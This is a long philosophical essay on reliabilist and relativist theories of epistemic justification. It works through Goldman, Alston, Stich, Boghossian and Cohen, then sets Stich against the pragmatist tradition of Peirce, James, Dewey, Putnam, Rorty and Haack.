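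Goldman settled on truth as the standard. On his criterion, a system of rules is right if it permits certain basic psychological processes and those processes yield a large enough proportion of true beliefs, which he calls the truth ratio. He thinks this ratio should be above 50 per cent but does not commit to an exact figure. The bold and cautious systems of reasoning that tied on their surplus of true beliefs differ on this measure, with truth ratios of about 73 per cent for the bold one and 86 for the cautious one. Someone who formed beliefs only about the easiest questions would do better still. Goldman thinks we want more from a mind than reliability, so he also counts speed and power, which is roughly the ability to answer many questions. Hatfield (1986) welcomes this decision in *Cognition and Epistemic Reliability*.

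Goldman evaluates processes because a belief can stand in the right logical relation to a person's other beliefs and still be a guess. William Alston discusses one of Goldman's examples in *Goldman on Epistemic Justification*. A man called Claude believes some premises and comes to believe a conclusion that follows from them, but he believes it on a hunch, without seeing that it follows. Claude isn't justified, even though he has good premises and a valid argument, because a habit of believing one's hunches would not reliably lead to the truth.

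Alston thinks Goldman is largely right, but he objects to a single minimum ratio for every process. We expect people to be right far more often about what they see in good light than about their early childhood, yet both kinds of belief can be justified. But if someone's eyesight were no more accurate than most people's earliest memories, we might well deny that his visual beliefs were justified. Alston would therefore set the minimum for many processes by what we can realistically expect of them. This makes the standard more complicated, but it still doesn't depend on what anyone wants.

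### Reliable where?

Since a process leads to the truth more often in some places than in others, an obvious proposal is to judge it by its results in the believer's own surroundings. But suppose a demon gives a woman exactly the experiences and memories you have, and that she reasons just as you do, except that nearly everything she believes about the world around her is false. Her processes are hopelessly unreliable where she is, so none of these beliefs would be justified. Most epistemologists who have written about the case find this hard to accept, because she is as careful as you are. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The New Evil Demon Problem* traces the objection to papers from 1983 and 1984 by Stewart Cohen, one of them with Keith Lehrer. (He is not the Cohen who debated with Stich.)

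This is why Goldman turned to normal worlds, where our general beliefs about reality are true, including the belief that our senses are mostly reliable. A process that is reliable in normal worlds counts as reliable in every world, so the demon's victim is justified in trusting her eyes.

The proposal gives bad results in the opposite kind of case. Alston imagines a world whose inhabitants are born with a tendency to believe their spontaneous fantasies, and where a kindly God makes sure that most of these fantasies are true. Since fantasy is unreliable in normal worlds, Goldman would have to call these beliefs unjustified, even though the method works as well for these people as perception does for us. Alston calls this chauvinism "of the most blatant sort".

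By 1988 Goldman had changed his mind. In "Strong and Weak Justification" he distinguished two ways a belief can be justified. It is strongly justified if it comes from a process reliable in the believer's own world and nearby worlds. It is weakly justified if, in Sosa's summary, it is "blameless though ill-formed". The fantasists' beliefs are strongly justified, while those of the demon's victim are only weakly justified. Laurence BonJour objected that the victim seems to be just as justified as we are, and that Goldman had merely found a lesser sense in which she is justified.

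### Two people and a demon

In his encyclopedia entry on epistemic relativism, Stich imagines two people who fall into a demon's power on the same day. Until then, one has reasoned much as we do and has usually been right. The other has reasoned in ways we would consider quite mad and has usually been wrong. The demon now gives them both evidence that only a lunatic would take as a sign of what is really going on. The sane victim accumulates false beliefs, while the mad one may start to be right fairly often.

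Suppose the sane man used to be right about 90 things in every hundred and the mad man about 20, and the demon changes these figures to 10 and 60. If we judge reasoning processes by how well they work where people use them, we have to rank the sane man's reasoning higher before the change and the mad man's higher afterwards. Stich concludes that the system a person ought to use depends on the person's environment.

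Stich says that any reliabilist evaluation will be very sensitive to the setting, but Goldman's 1986 proposal is an exception. The demon's world is not a normal one, so nothing that happens there can affect which of the two men reasons better. However, the proposal avoids relativity only by using our own picture of the world to judge people for whom that picture is false. This is odd if the point of reasoning is to get at the truth, and Goldman later gave the proposal up. A reliabilist who judges people's reasoning by how it works in their own world has to accept Stich's conclusion.

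Stich thinks that demons are only one of many things that can affect which system of reasoning best produces true beliefs. He suspects that it also depends on whether a society has writing, how its scholarly communities work and relate to politics and the economy, and how advanced its mathematics, science and technology are. Suppose two families in a village without writing disagree about where a boundary ran a century ago. The most reliable method may be to believe what several old people recite in the same words. Once the village has a land registry, someone who keeps to this method will make mistakes that a neighbor avoids by checking the register.

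A successful method can also change the environment so that a rival does better than it, as happens with technologies and genes. If everybody trusts documents with an official seal, forging seals becomes profitable, and more suspicious readers may begin to do better. Stich therefore expects that no method of inquiry will be best at every point in history. He presents this as a conjecture, but it is probably at least partly right.

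Hatfield's criticism of Goldman gives it some support. Goldman hoped that cognitive science would identify the basic processes by which all people form beliefs, so that epistemologists could assess how reliable they are. Hatfield doubts that such processes are reliable or unreliable in themselves. When people learn something new, for example, they may automatically search their memories for information that fits it. This will tend to lead them to the truth if most of their existing beliefs are true, and to entrench their mistakes if not. A person who sees the work of spirits everywhere will fit the same event into a very different picture from someone who thinks that everything consists of atoms. Even to recognize a chair, people must first learn the concept of a chair.

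Hatfield adds a point from the anthropologist Clifford Geertz, who held that human beings without a culture have never existed and could not exist. If Hatfield is right, we can assess how reliable a person is only after he has grown up in a culture and learned its methods. Goldman's project would then have to rely much more on the study of societies and less on psychology. But truth could still be its aim, since Hatfield's argument concerns only what we should measure.

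A reliabilist can accept all this variation. She can agree that the best method in one century may be a bad one in the next, and that if a demon deceived us, we might do better to reason in ways that now seem insane. But she will not let the ranking depend on what the reasoner wants. In the wood where ten mushrooms in a hundred were poisonous, she ranks the gatherer's strategy A above the more cautious strategy B for everybody, because A was right more often. If 80 in a hundred were poisonous, A would be right about 83 of them and B about 91, so she would rank B higher, again for everybody. Stich's ranking depends on how many mushrooms are poisonous too, but also on how much the gatherer wants to avoid being poisoned.

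The critic can admit that a woman terrified of poison is better off with B even in the first wood. The critic will say that the woman has a good practical reason to adopt a worse way of finding out about mushrooms, just as a nervous flyer may have a good reason not to read about plane crashes. Stich denies that we have any reason to call B worse, unless true beliefs matter to the woman in some other way.

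### Standards that hold for everyone

Goldman counts as an epistemic absolutist if truth is a standard that holds for everyone. Boghossian makes a stronger claim in *Fear of Knowledge* (2006). He thinks there are facts about which evidence justifies which beliefs, and that these facts do not depend on anyone's society. Suppose Galileo looks through a telescope, seems to see mountains on the moon, and is therefore justified in believing they exist. His opponent Cardinal Bellarmine, who took the Bible as an authority on the heavens, would then also be justified in believing it if he saw the same thing and knew as much about telescopes.

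Siegel, who had already attacked relativism in *Relativism Refuted* (1987), reviewed the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. He explains that the independence of justification is one part of what Boghossian calls the classical picture of knowledge. The picture also includes the claims that the world is largely independent of what we believe about it, and that our exposure to the evidence is sometimes enough to explain why we believe what we do.

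Boghossian attacks a doctrine he calls "equal validity", which holds that science is only one of many radically different and equally valid ways of knowing the world. His main example, which MacFarlane recalls in *Boghossian, Bellarmine, and Bayes*, concerns the origins of the Lakota people. Archaeologists say that their ancestors came to America across the Bering Strait, while the Lakota have said that they came from inside the earth. Someone who accepts equal validity need not choose between these accounts. Boghossian thinks that much of the doctrine's appeal comes from an unwillingness, after colonialism, to treat any culture as inferior. He replies that if the doctrine prevents the powerful from criticizing the beliefs of the oppressed, it also prevents the oppressed from criticizing the beliefs of the powerful.

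He also thinks the question matters a great deal outside philosophy. We rely on science to decide what to teach in schools, what evidence to admit in court and which policies to adopt. If other ways of knowing were just as good, we could not justify giving science this role. Boghossian had been making this kind of case since at least 1996, when he wrote *What the Sokal Hoax Ought to Teach Us* about a spoof article on the political implications of quantum gravity that the physicist Alan Sokal had sent to a leading journal of cultural studies. The essay's subtitle refers to the "pernicious consequences" of postmodernist relativism.

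Stich doesn't accept equal validity. He thinks a reasoning strategy is better or worse for a particular person depending on how well it serves her. But Boghossian's standards would also rule out Stich's view if they covered every question about how to reason, so it matters how much they cover. Boghossian's clearest example covers very little. He imagines a rule on which a person who seems to see a dog is both justified and not justified in believing that there is a dog in front of her. Nobody could defend this rule, so at least one fact makes some systems of reasoning better than others. But this fact would not help us choose between Galileo and Bellarmine, since neither contradicts himself in this way.

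Boghossian answers that Galileo and Bellarmine are less far apart than they seem. Bellarmine had to use his eyes to read the Bible, and he presumably trusted them about the weather. Siegel similarly objects that the case for relativism assumes rival systems have no significant overlap. If Bellarmine already relies on observation, Galileo can begin from something they both accept. Siegel also defends a more general standard, that a principle is justified if good reasons support it. He argues that anyone who demands a good reason to accept this standard already relies on it.

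Absolutists often treat the matter as settled. In June 2026 the philosopher Brian Leiter responded on his blog, Leiter Reports (2026), to a report that called the case against relativism about knowledge "overwhelming" and cited *Fear of Knowledge* and Thomas Nagel's *The Last Word*. Leiter pointed out that some very eminent philosophers have held views with relativist implications. His main example was W. V. Quine, who wrote that as far as our knowledge is concerned, physical objects and Homer's gods differ "only in degree and not in kind". Kwame Anthony Appiah objected that the philosophers Leiter had named would be astonished to hear that they made reasons for belief relative to political ones. Leiter replied that he had not said this, and that Nagel himself criticizes Quine for relativism. Neither this exchange nor the two books is mainly about Stich's kind of relativism.

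### What would be lost

If standards were valid only within a system, some apparent disagreements would turn out not to be disagreements. Galileo says that his observations justify the Copernican theory, and Bellarmine says that they don't. Boghossian's relativist has to take each man to be talking about what follows from the system that man accepts. They may then both be right, like two people on the telephone, one in New York who says it is noon and one in Rome who says it is six in the evening. Boghossian (2007), in *The Case against Epistemic Relativism*, adds that claims of this kind are no longer about what anyone ought to believe. A person can work out what follows from the rules of astrology without thinking that anybody should accept it.

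He also argues that if I accept my method because it is reliable, I have to regard a conflicting method as mistaken, so I can't consistently call it just as correct. This argument is strong against a relativist who cares about reliability but weaker against Stich, because someone who uses a strategy to serve her own ends can agree that a different one serves yours.

Absolutists also want to distinguish giving someone a reason to change her mind from merely getting her to change it. Siegel assumes that someone who defends a view against an opponent offers a defense that ought rationally to persuade the opponent. Without any shared standard, it is hard to say how this differs from wearing the opponent down. Stich and Nisbett had conceded something like this when they allowed that social power might settle some disputes about justification.

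In a 1991 symposium on Stich's book, L. Jonathan Cohen claimed that everyone with an intellectual conscience believes they can, at least in principle, teach anyone the correct rules of inference. Stich replied by asking how Cohen would distinguish teaching from other ways of changing people's minds, such as drugs or brain surgery. He also thought the claim plainly false of some people with severe mental disabilities. Cohen could limit his claim to healthy adults, but he would then be predicting what they would accept after enough teaching, and Stich could reasonably ask for evidence.

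Absolutists also want to be able to say that a whole community is wrong. Suppose every doctor in a country judges a treatment only by how many treated patients recover, and so prescribes one that does nothing. If the doctors' agreement were enough to make this a good inference, nobody could say they had made a mistake. If they later learned to compare treated patients with untreated ones, an absolutist would call this progress, but a standard relativist could say only that they had moved from one system to another, each correct by its own rules.

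Stich can call the doctors' old method a mistake and the new one an improvement, because the doctors want their patients to recover and the old method leads them to waste time and money on a useless treatment. He can recognize progress whenever people want roughly the same things before and after the change. If their aims have also changed, he can only say that the new method is better for the people who now use it, while a reliabilist can still compare how many true beliefs the two methods produce.

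### One world to be known

In his other argument in the symposium, Cohen accepted that people who reflect carefully may reach different but equally coherent principles in ethics and politics, because they may value different possible worlds. He denied that this could happen with principles of inference, since "there is only one world to be known".

Cohen did not develop the argument, but it might go like this. Suppose two people reason from the same evidence and reach contradictory conclusions about the world. There is only one world, so at least one of them is wrong. If the aim of reasoning is to know that world, their ways of reasoning can't both be good.

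In his encyclopedia entry, Stich considers a similar complaint, that relativism cuts the connection between inquiry and truth. He accepts that if two people each have the best system for them and still end up with conflicting beliefs, then good reasoning does not guarantee truth, but reasoning and truth can still be connected. On a reliabilist account, people who reason well do the best job possible of finding truths and avoiding falsehoods, and he thinks it would be unreasonable to expect more. The existence of one world also doesn't imply that there is one best way to find out about it, because the best way can depend on where the inquirer starts.

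This reply works for reliabilists, but Stich is not one. Two gatherers in the same wood might look at the same mushroom, one using A and calling it safe, the other using B and calling it poisonous. One of them is wrong, but on Stich's view each may still have the strategy that is best for her, and the one who is wrong may have no reason to adopt the other's. Stich has to accept that two people with the same evidence can go on disagreeing about a plain matter of fact while both reason as well as anyone could ask. This is not a contradiction, but Cohen might fairly say that at least one of the two has stopped trying to find out what the world is like.

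Stich replied briefly to Cohen. He warned that philosophers have often tried and failed to draw conclusions about what exists from premises about how we know it, but he suspected that Cohen was "on to something". He admitted that he had said nothing in his book about what his relativism implied for metaphysics because he "didn't know what to say".

Stich could have said that there is one world, that facts about it do not depend on us, and that only the value of a reasoning strategy varies from person to person. Doctors say much the same about drugs, which help some patients and harm others although the same chemistry governs every body. But Stich's view of truth complicates this answer. He thinks that a belief is a state of the brain, and that it is true or false only because we have a way of matching such states to conditions in the world, which he calls an interpretation function. He also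 thinks that many other functions would match them differently, and that ours is special mainly because it is ours. If so, Cohen can be right that there is only one world, but this does not show that only one thing counts as getting it right.

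## Pragmatists who deny that they are relativists

More than a century before Cohen, Charles Sanders Peirce, the founder of the pragmatic tradition, made much the same appeal to the one world there is to know. Several of the tradition's best-known members have agreed with him that we can judge thinking by its results without giving up common standards. They defended this view in very different ways, and some of their defences are not available to Stich.

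### Peirce and the settling of opinion

Peirce, in *The Fixation of Belief* (1877), holds that reasoning is good if it leads from true premises to true conclusions, whether or not we feel any urge to draw them. So far he agrees with Goldman. But he also asks why people inquire, and there he sounds more like Stich. He describes belief as a habit that shapes how we act, and doubt as an irritation that we struggle to get rid of. He calls this struggle inquiry and thinks its only object is to settle our opinions. In his view, we are satisfied as soon as we firmly believe something, whether it is true or false, even if we imagine that we also want a true opinion.

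If all we want is to be rid of doubt, any method that removes it ought to do. The simplest is tenacity, which means holding on to what one already believes and avoiding anything that might disturb it. A friend once begged Peirce not to read a certain newspaper, for fear that he would stop believing in free trade. Peirce says it would be "an egotistical impertinence" to call this method irrational, because that would only mean that it is not ours. He even grants that it can benefit the believer. If death is the end, a man who is certain of heaven enjoys his certainty and never finds out that he was wrong.

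Peirce thinks tenacity fails because we live among other people. The tenacious man notices that his neighbours think differently, and he loses confidence when it occurs to him that their opinions may be as good as his. The method of authority, in which a state teaches everyone one doctrine and terrifies dissenters into silence, works better. But no state can regulate opinion on every subject, and a few people will always realise that they hold their views only because of where they grew up. Stich has the same worry about our concept of justification. The a priori method lets people talk freely and adopt whatever seems "agreeable to reason". Plato found it agreeable to reason that the distances between the heavenly spheres should match the lengths of strings that sound in harmony, but someone else might prefer Kepler's idea that the spheres fit around the regular solids. Peirce thinks this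 method makes inquiry a matter of taste, which follows fashion.

Peirce concludes that our beliefs will stay settled only if they are determined by something our thinking does not affect. The method of science settles beliefs in this way. It assumes that real things exist independently of our opinions and affect our senses in regular ways, and that anyone with enough experience who reasons enough about them will reach the same conclusion.

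Peirce sees that he cannot use science to prove this assumption without arguing in a circle. He replies that people do not come to doubt the scientific method by practising it, as they do with the other methods, that everybody already uses it for many purposes, and that it has been wonderfully successful in settling opinion. He adds that two conflicting opinions would not bother anyone who did not suppose that there is one thing both ought to represent. This last argument is weak, because his own account of tenacity suggests that people may dislike disagreement simply because they are social animals.

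Peirce's case against the other methods is largely psychological, and Stich could accept most of it. A hermit might do very well with tenacity, and Peirce says that for most people there may be no better method than authority. In the end he appeals to his readers' wish for their opinions to agree with the facts, and argues that only science gives them a reason to expect this. The appeal will not move someone who lacks the wish, although Peirce also thinks it immoral to avoid examining a belief for fear that it may turn out rotten.

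One of Peirce's points counts even against a person who doesn't care about truth. Peirce says that only science can be followed rightly or wrongly, because a tenacious man who thinks some precaution is necessary has no further test to apply. Suppose the friend avoids the newspaper but dines with an economist and comes home a protectionist. He protected his belief badly, but we can discover this only by looking at what happened to him. Stich's pragmatism depends on facts in the same way. Anyone who wants to know whether tenacity would be best for the friend must use something like Peirce's fourth method to find out what tenacity would lead to.

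### Truth as the opinion inquiry would reach

*How to Make Our Ideas Clear* (Peirce, 1878) uses the speed of light to explain truth. Fizeau timed light with a spinning toothed wheel and Foucault with a rotating mirror, while astronomers used the eclipses of Jupiter's moons. Fizeau's first result was about 315,000 kilometres per second and Foucault's about 298,000, compared with a modern figure of just under 300,000. As investigators improve their methods, Peirce says, their results move steadily towards the same centre, whatever they expected at the start. He defines truth as the opinion "fated to be ultimately agreed to by all who investigate", and the real as what that opinion represents.

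Peirce denies that his account makes truth depend on what you, I or any finite number of people think. On his view, the whole human race might accept a falsehood for as long as humans existed, but another species that later investigated the question far enough would reach the true opinion. A community's settled beliefs can therefore be false even if every member is content with them, a claim that standard relativists cannot easily make.

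The obvious difficulty is that much evidence is lost forever. Peirce himself raises it, citing the lost books of the ancients. He replies that we cannot be sure any clear question would resist investigation forever, since only a few years earlier nobody would have expected us to learn what the stars are made of. This example gives less reason for hope about what a particular Roman ate on a particular morning. Peirce's later statements put more weight on what would happen under better conditions. According to *Peirce on Truth as the Predestinate Opinion* (Atkins, 2018), he came to say that truth is what we would believe if we could work out the right method of inquiry.

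The Canadian philosopher Cheryl Misak defends a Peircean account of truth in *Truth and the End of Inquiry* (1991). She reads Peirce as explaining what we commit ourselves to when we call a belief true, rather than as defining truth. We commit ourselves to the belief standing up to any evidence and argument, however far we took the inquiry. When we investigate a question we have to hope that it has an answer, but we needn't claim that every question does. This reading tells us less about what truth is, but it still conflicts with relativism, because a belief may suit me or my community perfectly and yet fail to stand up to further inquiry. Misak also argues that a state of mind that did not respond to reasons at all would hardly be a belief, which makes Peirce's method of tenacity, clinging to a belief whatever the evidence, worse than impractical.

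### James and the useful falsehood

William James made the tradition much more widely known and was responsible for most of its bad reputation. In *Pragmatism's Conception of Truth*, a lecture from his book *Pragmatism*, James (1907) accepts the dictionary's account of truth as agreement with reality and asks what "agreement" means. Our idea of a clock's face may copy the clock, but most of us have no accurate picture of its works. James suggests that an idea agrees with reality if it helps us deal with that reality successfully. A starving man lost in the woods sees what looks like a cow path and thinks there is a house at the end of it. If he follows the path and finds the house, his experience has verified the idea.

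James thought that most true beliefs are never verified. He compared them to banknotes, which people accept because somebody could exchange them for cash if necessary. None of his audience had seen the inside of the clock on the wall, for example, but they timed the lecture by it without any trouble. He summed up his view by calling the true "only the expedient in the way of our thinking", a phrase his critics kept quoting against him. He added that he meant expedient in the long run and on the whole.

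In *Professor James' "Pragmatism"*, G. E. Moore takes James literally and argues that some true ideas are of no use to anyone. Someone may idly count the dots on the back of a playing card, get the number right and never think of it again. Moore also argues that some true ideas cannot be verified. A week after a game of whist, the players may disagree about whether one of them held the seven of diamonds, after someone has destroyed the pack. One side is right, but most likely no one will ever be able to show which.

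Moore's best-known objection is that false ideas can be useful. A man whose watch is slow believes it is right, so he misses his train, and the train crashes. James can partly answer this with his phrase "in the long run", since someone who goes on trusting a slow watch will sooner or later miss something he wanted to catch. Moore replies that an untrue idea might still be useful for an indefinitely long time, so the phrase amounts only to a prophecy that false ideas will some day stop being useful. He hopes that the prophecy will come true, but he cannot believe that James meant nothing more. He also points out that James elsewhere calls an idea true "so long as to believe it is profitable to our lives", with no mention of the long run.

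James had a better answer available in his own lecture. He requires a true idea to fit the rest of our experience as well as to be useful. If the man with the slow watch looked at the station clock, he would see that it contradicts his belief. That conflict makes the belief false on James's account, however lucky it was, and the crash has no bearing on this. If James relies on this answer, "expedient" means something much narrower than it seemed to, and the doctrine becomes less startling and easier to believe.

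Bertrand Russell made a more logical objection in a review that he later reprinted as *William James's Conception of Truth* (1908). On James's account, he argued, to say it is true that other people exist is just to say that believing in them is useful. Believing that they exist is then the same as believing that this belief is useful, which seems to leave out whether they actually exist. He also remarked that it is far easier to settle whether popes have always been infallible than whether thinking them infallible has good effects on the whole.

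In *The Meaning of Truth* (1909), James says that Russell has confused what a belief is about with what makes it true. Someone who calls a speech eloquent means that it has a certain power over its audience, but the speech need not be about eloquence. Likewise, a man who believes that other people exist has a belief about other people, while the pragmatist who says that the belief works is talking about the belief. James insists that if his statement that something exists is true, the thing must exist.

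This is a good reply to the charge that James had lost the object, but a weaker one to the charge that he confused being true with seeming true. James goes on to say that his belief that Shakespeare wrote the plays may be perfectly true for him, even according to a pragmatist critic who thinks Shakespeare did not write them. In an essay on pragmatism in *Philosophical Essays* (1910), Russell mocks a similar distinction drawn by James's ally F. C. S. Schiller. A grocer who sells margarine as butter does not give the word "butter" a second meaning, because he and his customer both mean butter and the grocer is wrong. In the same way, "true for me" seems to mean only that I think it true.

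Russell (1959), in *My Philosophical Development*, still took James to mean that a truth is anything it pays to believe, and said he had never been able to find another meaning in the words. Rasmussen (2024), in *Russell, James, and Rorty*, also reads James as holding that a useful belief is bound to be true. IAI's *Russell vs American philosophers and the attack on truth*, however, argues that Russell's quarrel with James rests on a caricature, because for James we are always negotiating with a world that resists us. Latinov (2025), in *Bertrand Russell and the Ethics of Truth*, points out that Russell adopted James's idea about the relation between mind and matter even while he rejected his account of truth. The sympathetic reading fits James's lecture better, although James did write the slogans that Russell attacked.

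James called pragmatists "typical relativists" but rejected nearly everything his critics meant by the word. Two German professors, Heinrich Rickert and Hugo Münsterberg, had accused pragmatists of "relativismus" and of reviving the ancient sophist Protagoras's doctrine that man is the measure of all things. They said that a relativist cannot form the idea of absolute truth. James said that he could form it, and that he meant by it the set of opinions on which people would converge in the long run of experience. He expected his own theory to be among them. He thought that no real relativist had ever denied this ideal, and that relativists deny instead that anyone can be certain of having reached it. He also thought that experience gives people a common standard, so that those who have had more of it are better authorities.

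### Dewey's situations

James's critics could complain that "satisfaction" varies from person to person. John Dewey tried to remove this difficulty by asking what an inquiry has to satisfy. In his *Logic* (1938), he describes inquiry as the controlled transformation of an unsettled situation into a settled one. Brown (2009), in *Science and Experience*, admits that Dewey's book is dense and intimidating, and recalls that both Russell and Rudolf Carnap panned it. But Brown thinks it is a better starting point than later philosophy of science for asking how science grows out of ordinary life.

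Dewey gives the example of a fire alarm in a crowded hall. People do not know what to do, and they may get out safely or be trampled. But some facts are already fixed, such as where the fire, the aisles and the exits are, and the audience has to use them to find a way out. Dewey insists that the situation itself is doubtful, so a person cannot settle it merely by changing his state of mind. A man who calms himself by assuming the alarm is false is still in danger from the fire.

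What counts as good inquiry therefore varies with the problem. Someone in a burning hall should look for the nearest exit and leave, without spending ten minutes on the cause of the fire. The investigator who arrives the next morning should spend weeks on the cause. Their tasks differ, but whether each succeeds depends on facts about the building.

Russell did not see how Dewey's view differed from James's. In *A History of Western Philosophy* (1945) he imagined asking a follower of Dewey whether he had had coffee with his breakfast. An ordinary man would try to remember. The follower would first have to believe that he had, then believe that he had not, and compare the consequences. Dewey had answered an earlier version of this criticism in 1941, saying that by satisfaction he meant satisfaction of the conditions set by the problem. An inquirer may be pleased to have solved the problem,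 but the pleasure has no bearing on whether the solution is right. If a doctor needs to know about the coffee before a blood test, the patient should consult his memory, and perhaps the cup in the sink, even if he would prefer to give the other answer.

Dewey's answer separates the problem from the inquirer's wishes, but those wishes partly determine what the problem is. When an alarm sounds in a building, a man who only wants to get out faces a different problem from a man whose child is somewhere inside. Dewey can accept this and still say that once there is a problem, the facts determine what solves it.

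### Putnam and Rorty

Hilary Putnam thought that people who worry about relativism often assume they must choose between a standard outside every human tradition and no standard at all. He rejected that choice in his 1982 essay "Why Reason Can't Be Naturalized". Reason is "immanent", because we always use it within some language and set of practices, but it is also "transcendent", because we use it to criticise those practices. In the 1830s, for example, the French physician Pierre Louis counted what happened to pneumonia patients whose doctors bled them, and found that bleeding did much less good than doctors supposed. He had learned medicine from people who bled their patients, and he had no standpoint outside medicine. But he and his colleagues all wanted patients to recover, and judging bleeding by that shared aim was enough to show that an established practice was doing badly.

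In *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), Putnam described truth as what it would be rational to accept under ideal conditions for inquiry. He said we can never reach such conditions but can approach them, much as physicists can approach a frictionless surface. Like Peirce, he allowed that everyone could be wrong at once.

Richard Rorty thought that this was still too much to ask. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Rorty* identifies his main target as the idea that knowledge is the mind's mirroring of the world. He argued that if we give up this idea, we have no reason to ask whether our best-justified beliefs also correspond to something beyond them. In *Universalist Grandeur, Romantic Depth, Pragmatist Cunning*, Rorty traces the fear of relativism to Plato, who answered Protagoras by claiming that something beyond humanity sets a standard we must respect.

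In "Solidarity or Objectivity?" (1985), Rorty separates three views that people call relativism. The first is that every belief is as good as every other, which he calls self-refuting. The second is that "true" has as many meanings as there are ways of justifying beliefs. He calls this eccentric, because "true" seems to be a term of praise that means the same in every culture, just as "good" does, though people apply it to different things. The third is that there is nothing to say about truth or rationality beyond describing how our own society justifies beliefs. Rorty accepts this view and calls it ethnocentric. He sees no reason to call it relativist, because he is recommending that we do without a theory of truth, rather than proposing one on which truth is relative to something.

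Rorty had already argued in a 1980 address that nobody, except "the occasional cooperative freshman", thinks two incompatible opinions on an important topic are equally good. Real disputes, he said, are about particular alternatives, and people who have to choose between them always find something to say for one over the other. James had said nearly the same about the relativists who had "actually walked the earth". This is a fair point about what people do, but it does not show that they are entitled to prefer one opinion to another.

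For Rorty, being ethnocentric means dividing people into those to whom we must justify our beliefs and everyone else. The first group consists of people who share enough of our beliefs for a useful conversation. We have to start from where we are, so there are many views we cannot take seriously. We can still improve our beliefs. Saying that a well-justified belief may not be true only means that somebody may come up with a better idea.

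Putnam objected that Rorty's account leaves out something we all take for granted. In *Realism with a Human Face* (1990), he held that whether a statement is warranted does not depend on whether most of one's cultural peers would say so, and that our standards are products of history that reflect our interests and that we can reform for the better. Rorty had said that a reform is better if it comes to seem clearly better than what it replaced. Putnam replied that if a fascist movement won, its ideas would seem better to the people who had come to accept them, but the change would not be a reform.

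Rorty replied in "Putnam and the Relativist Menace" (1993). He agreed with Putnam about history, interests and the possibility of reform, but he thought that warrant was a sociological matter, which we find out by seeing how a person's peers receive what she says. He said that reforms must seem better to us, and by "us" he meant people we could recognise as better versions of ourselves, not just anybody who came after us. These people would be educated, tolerant "wet liberals" who are always willing to hear the other side, so the victorious fascists would not qualify. He could not see what Putnam's ideal conditions could be other than the conditions such people would choose.

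This answers Putnam's example, but if the fascists have their own picture of better versions of themselves, Rorty can say only that he prefers his. He admitted this freely, and he thought that Putnam could say no more, since Putnam also denies that we can step outside every tradition. Putnam's position is easier to apply to someone like Louis, who was right about bleeding before his colleagues were persuaded. If warrant consists in how one's peers respond, it is hard to explain why his colleagues ought to have been persuaded by his figures. Rorty would have to appeal to the colleagues as they would be at their best, which brings him close to Putnam. In *Социоэтноцентризм Рорти* ("Rorty's Socio-ethnocentrism"), I. D. Dzhokhadze (2020) finds another tension, between Rorty's view that justification is a matter of acceptance by the community and the fact that the overwhelming majority do not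 share his rejection of the idea that our beliefs represent the world.

### Haack's charge of vulgar pragmatism

The British philosopher Susan Haack regards Peirce as the tradition's best philosopher and thinks that Rorty betrayed him. In *Evidence and Inquiry* (1993), she devotes a chapter to Rorty and Stich, whom she calls "vulgar" pragmatists. Peirce himself had already been unhappy with how other writers used the word "pragmatism". In 1905 he renamed his own doctrine "pragmaticism", a word he thought "ugly enough to be safe from kidnappers".

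Haack distinguishes stating our standards of good evidence from showing that beliefs which meet them are likely to be true. She thinks epistemology needs both, and that Rorty and Stich abandon the second task. Rorty abandons it because he thinks our standards answer to nothing except our own practice, and Stich because he thinks we have no good reason to care whether our beliefs are true.

She argues that Rorty's view would make honest inquiry impossible for anybody who accepted it. They could follow their community's ways of justifying beliefs but could not regard them as a reason to think that anything was true, so they would have to be cynical about their own arguments. Rorty can reply that people don't need a theory of why arguments work to find one convincing, just as they don't need a theory of humour to laugh. This seems right about most people most of the time. It is less convincing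 when somebody doubts the standards themselves, because they are then asking for the kind of reason that Rorty says we cannot have.

Against Stich, Haack argues that to believe something is to accept it as true, so truth cannot be just one of many things a person might or might not want from beliefs. Her argument has force against Strategy B, the more suspicious of the two mushroom strategies, which leads its user to reject 50 mushrooms in a hundred, 40 of them safe. If the user learns this, she can hardly go on believing that each rejected mushroom is poisonous, since four out of five are not. She can still leave them alone, but she will now believe only that each might be poisonous. A strategy that Stich would recommend to her may therefore work only as long as she does not know how often it is wrong. This limits how far anyone can deliberately choose beliefs for their usefulness, though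 it does not show that the strategy is bad for her.

Critics are right that Rorty and Stich have both given up on ratifying our standards by their connection with truth, but the two differ greatly. Rorty thinks that we can only start from our own community's ways of justifying beliefs. Stich thinks that their being ours is no reason to favor them, and he rejected the idea that good reasoning is whatever one's group endorses when he considered the followers of the mad guru. He asks whether our standards bring us what we value instead of whether they lead to truth, and the answer may embarrass us. Haack's complaint about cynicism therefore fits Rorty better than Stich, because Stich's reasoner has an excellent reason to use her strategy if it brings her what she values.

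Haack also explains why people who share standards can seem to have different ones. She compares inquiry to solving a crossword, where we judge each entry by its clue and its fit with the entries that cross it. Two solvers who have filled in 4 down differently may disagree about 7 across although they judge entries in the same way. If this is what divides Galileo and Bellarmine, their dispute does not support standard relativism. But Haack's explanation does not answer Stich, because his relativism does not depend on people having different standards of evidence.

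### Stich among the pragmatists

Stich is closest to James. In his lecture on truth, James calls having true ideas "only a preliminary means towards other vital satisfactions", and says that our duty to seek them is part of a general duty to do what pays. He asks what difference any doctrine would make in somebody's life. Stich asks the same about justification, and borrows James's talk of "cash value".

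James and Stich differ about what follows when a false belief is useful. James tried to tie truth to usefulness, so he had to explain away the man with the slow watch. Stich can agree with Moore and Russell that useful beliefs may be false, and he then asks why we should prefer the true belief in such a case. He escapes the most famous objections to pragmatism because he does not claim that truth consists in usefulness.

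James also set limits on when people may let their hopes decide what they believe. His defense of the "will to believe" concerned momentous questions, such as whether life is worth living, where the evidence is incomplete and waiting for proof may amount to answering no. Stich sets no such limits. On his account, a person should adopt a way of reasoning that ignores good evidence if doing so is feasible and would serve her better.

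Like Dewey, Stich thinks that a method is good for a purpose and in particular surroundings, and that whether it succeeds is a matter of fact. But for Dewey the problem sets the conditions that a solution must meet, whereas for Stich the person's values determine what counts as success. Like Putnam, Stich is willing to criticise the practices he grew up with, though he does not expect critics from different traditions to converge. He has little in common with Rorty, although Haack puts them in the same chapter. Rorty tells us to rely on our own community without apology, which for Stich would mean trusting an accident of birth.

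Peirce, James, Dewey, Putnam and even Rorty each keep at least one test that does not vary with what an individual wants. Peirce's test is the opinion that all investigators would reach, James's is the pressure of experience, Dewey's is the demands of the problem, Putnam's is the ideal of rational acceptability, and Rorty's is whether inquirers can satisfy their peers. Stich, by contrast, requires reasoning to satisfy only the values of the person whose interests matter for the purpose at hand.

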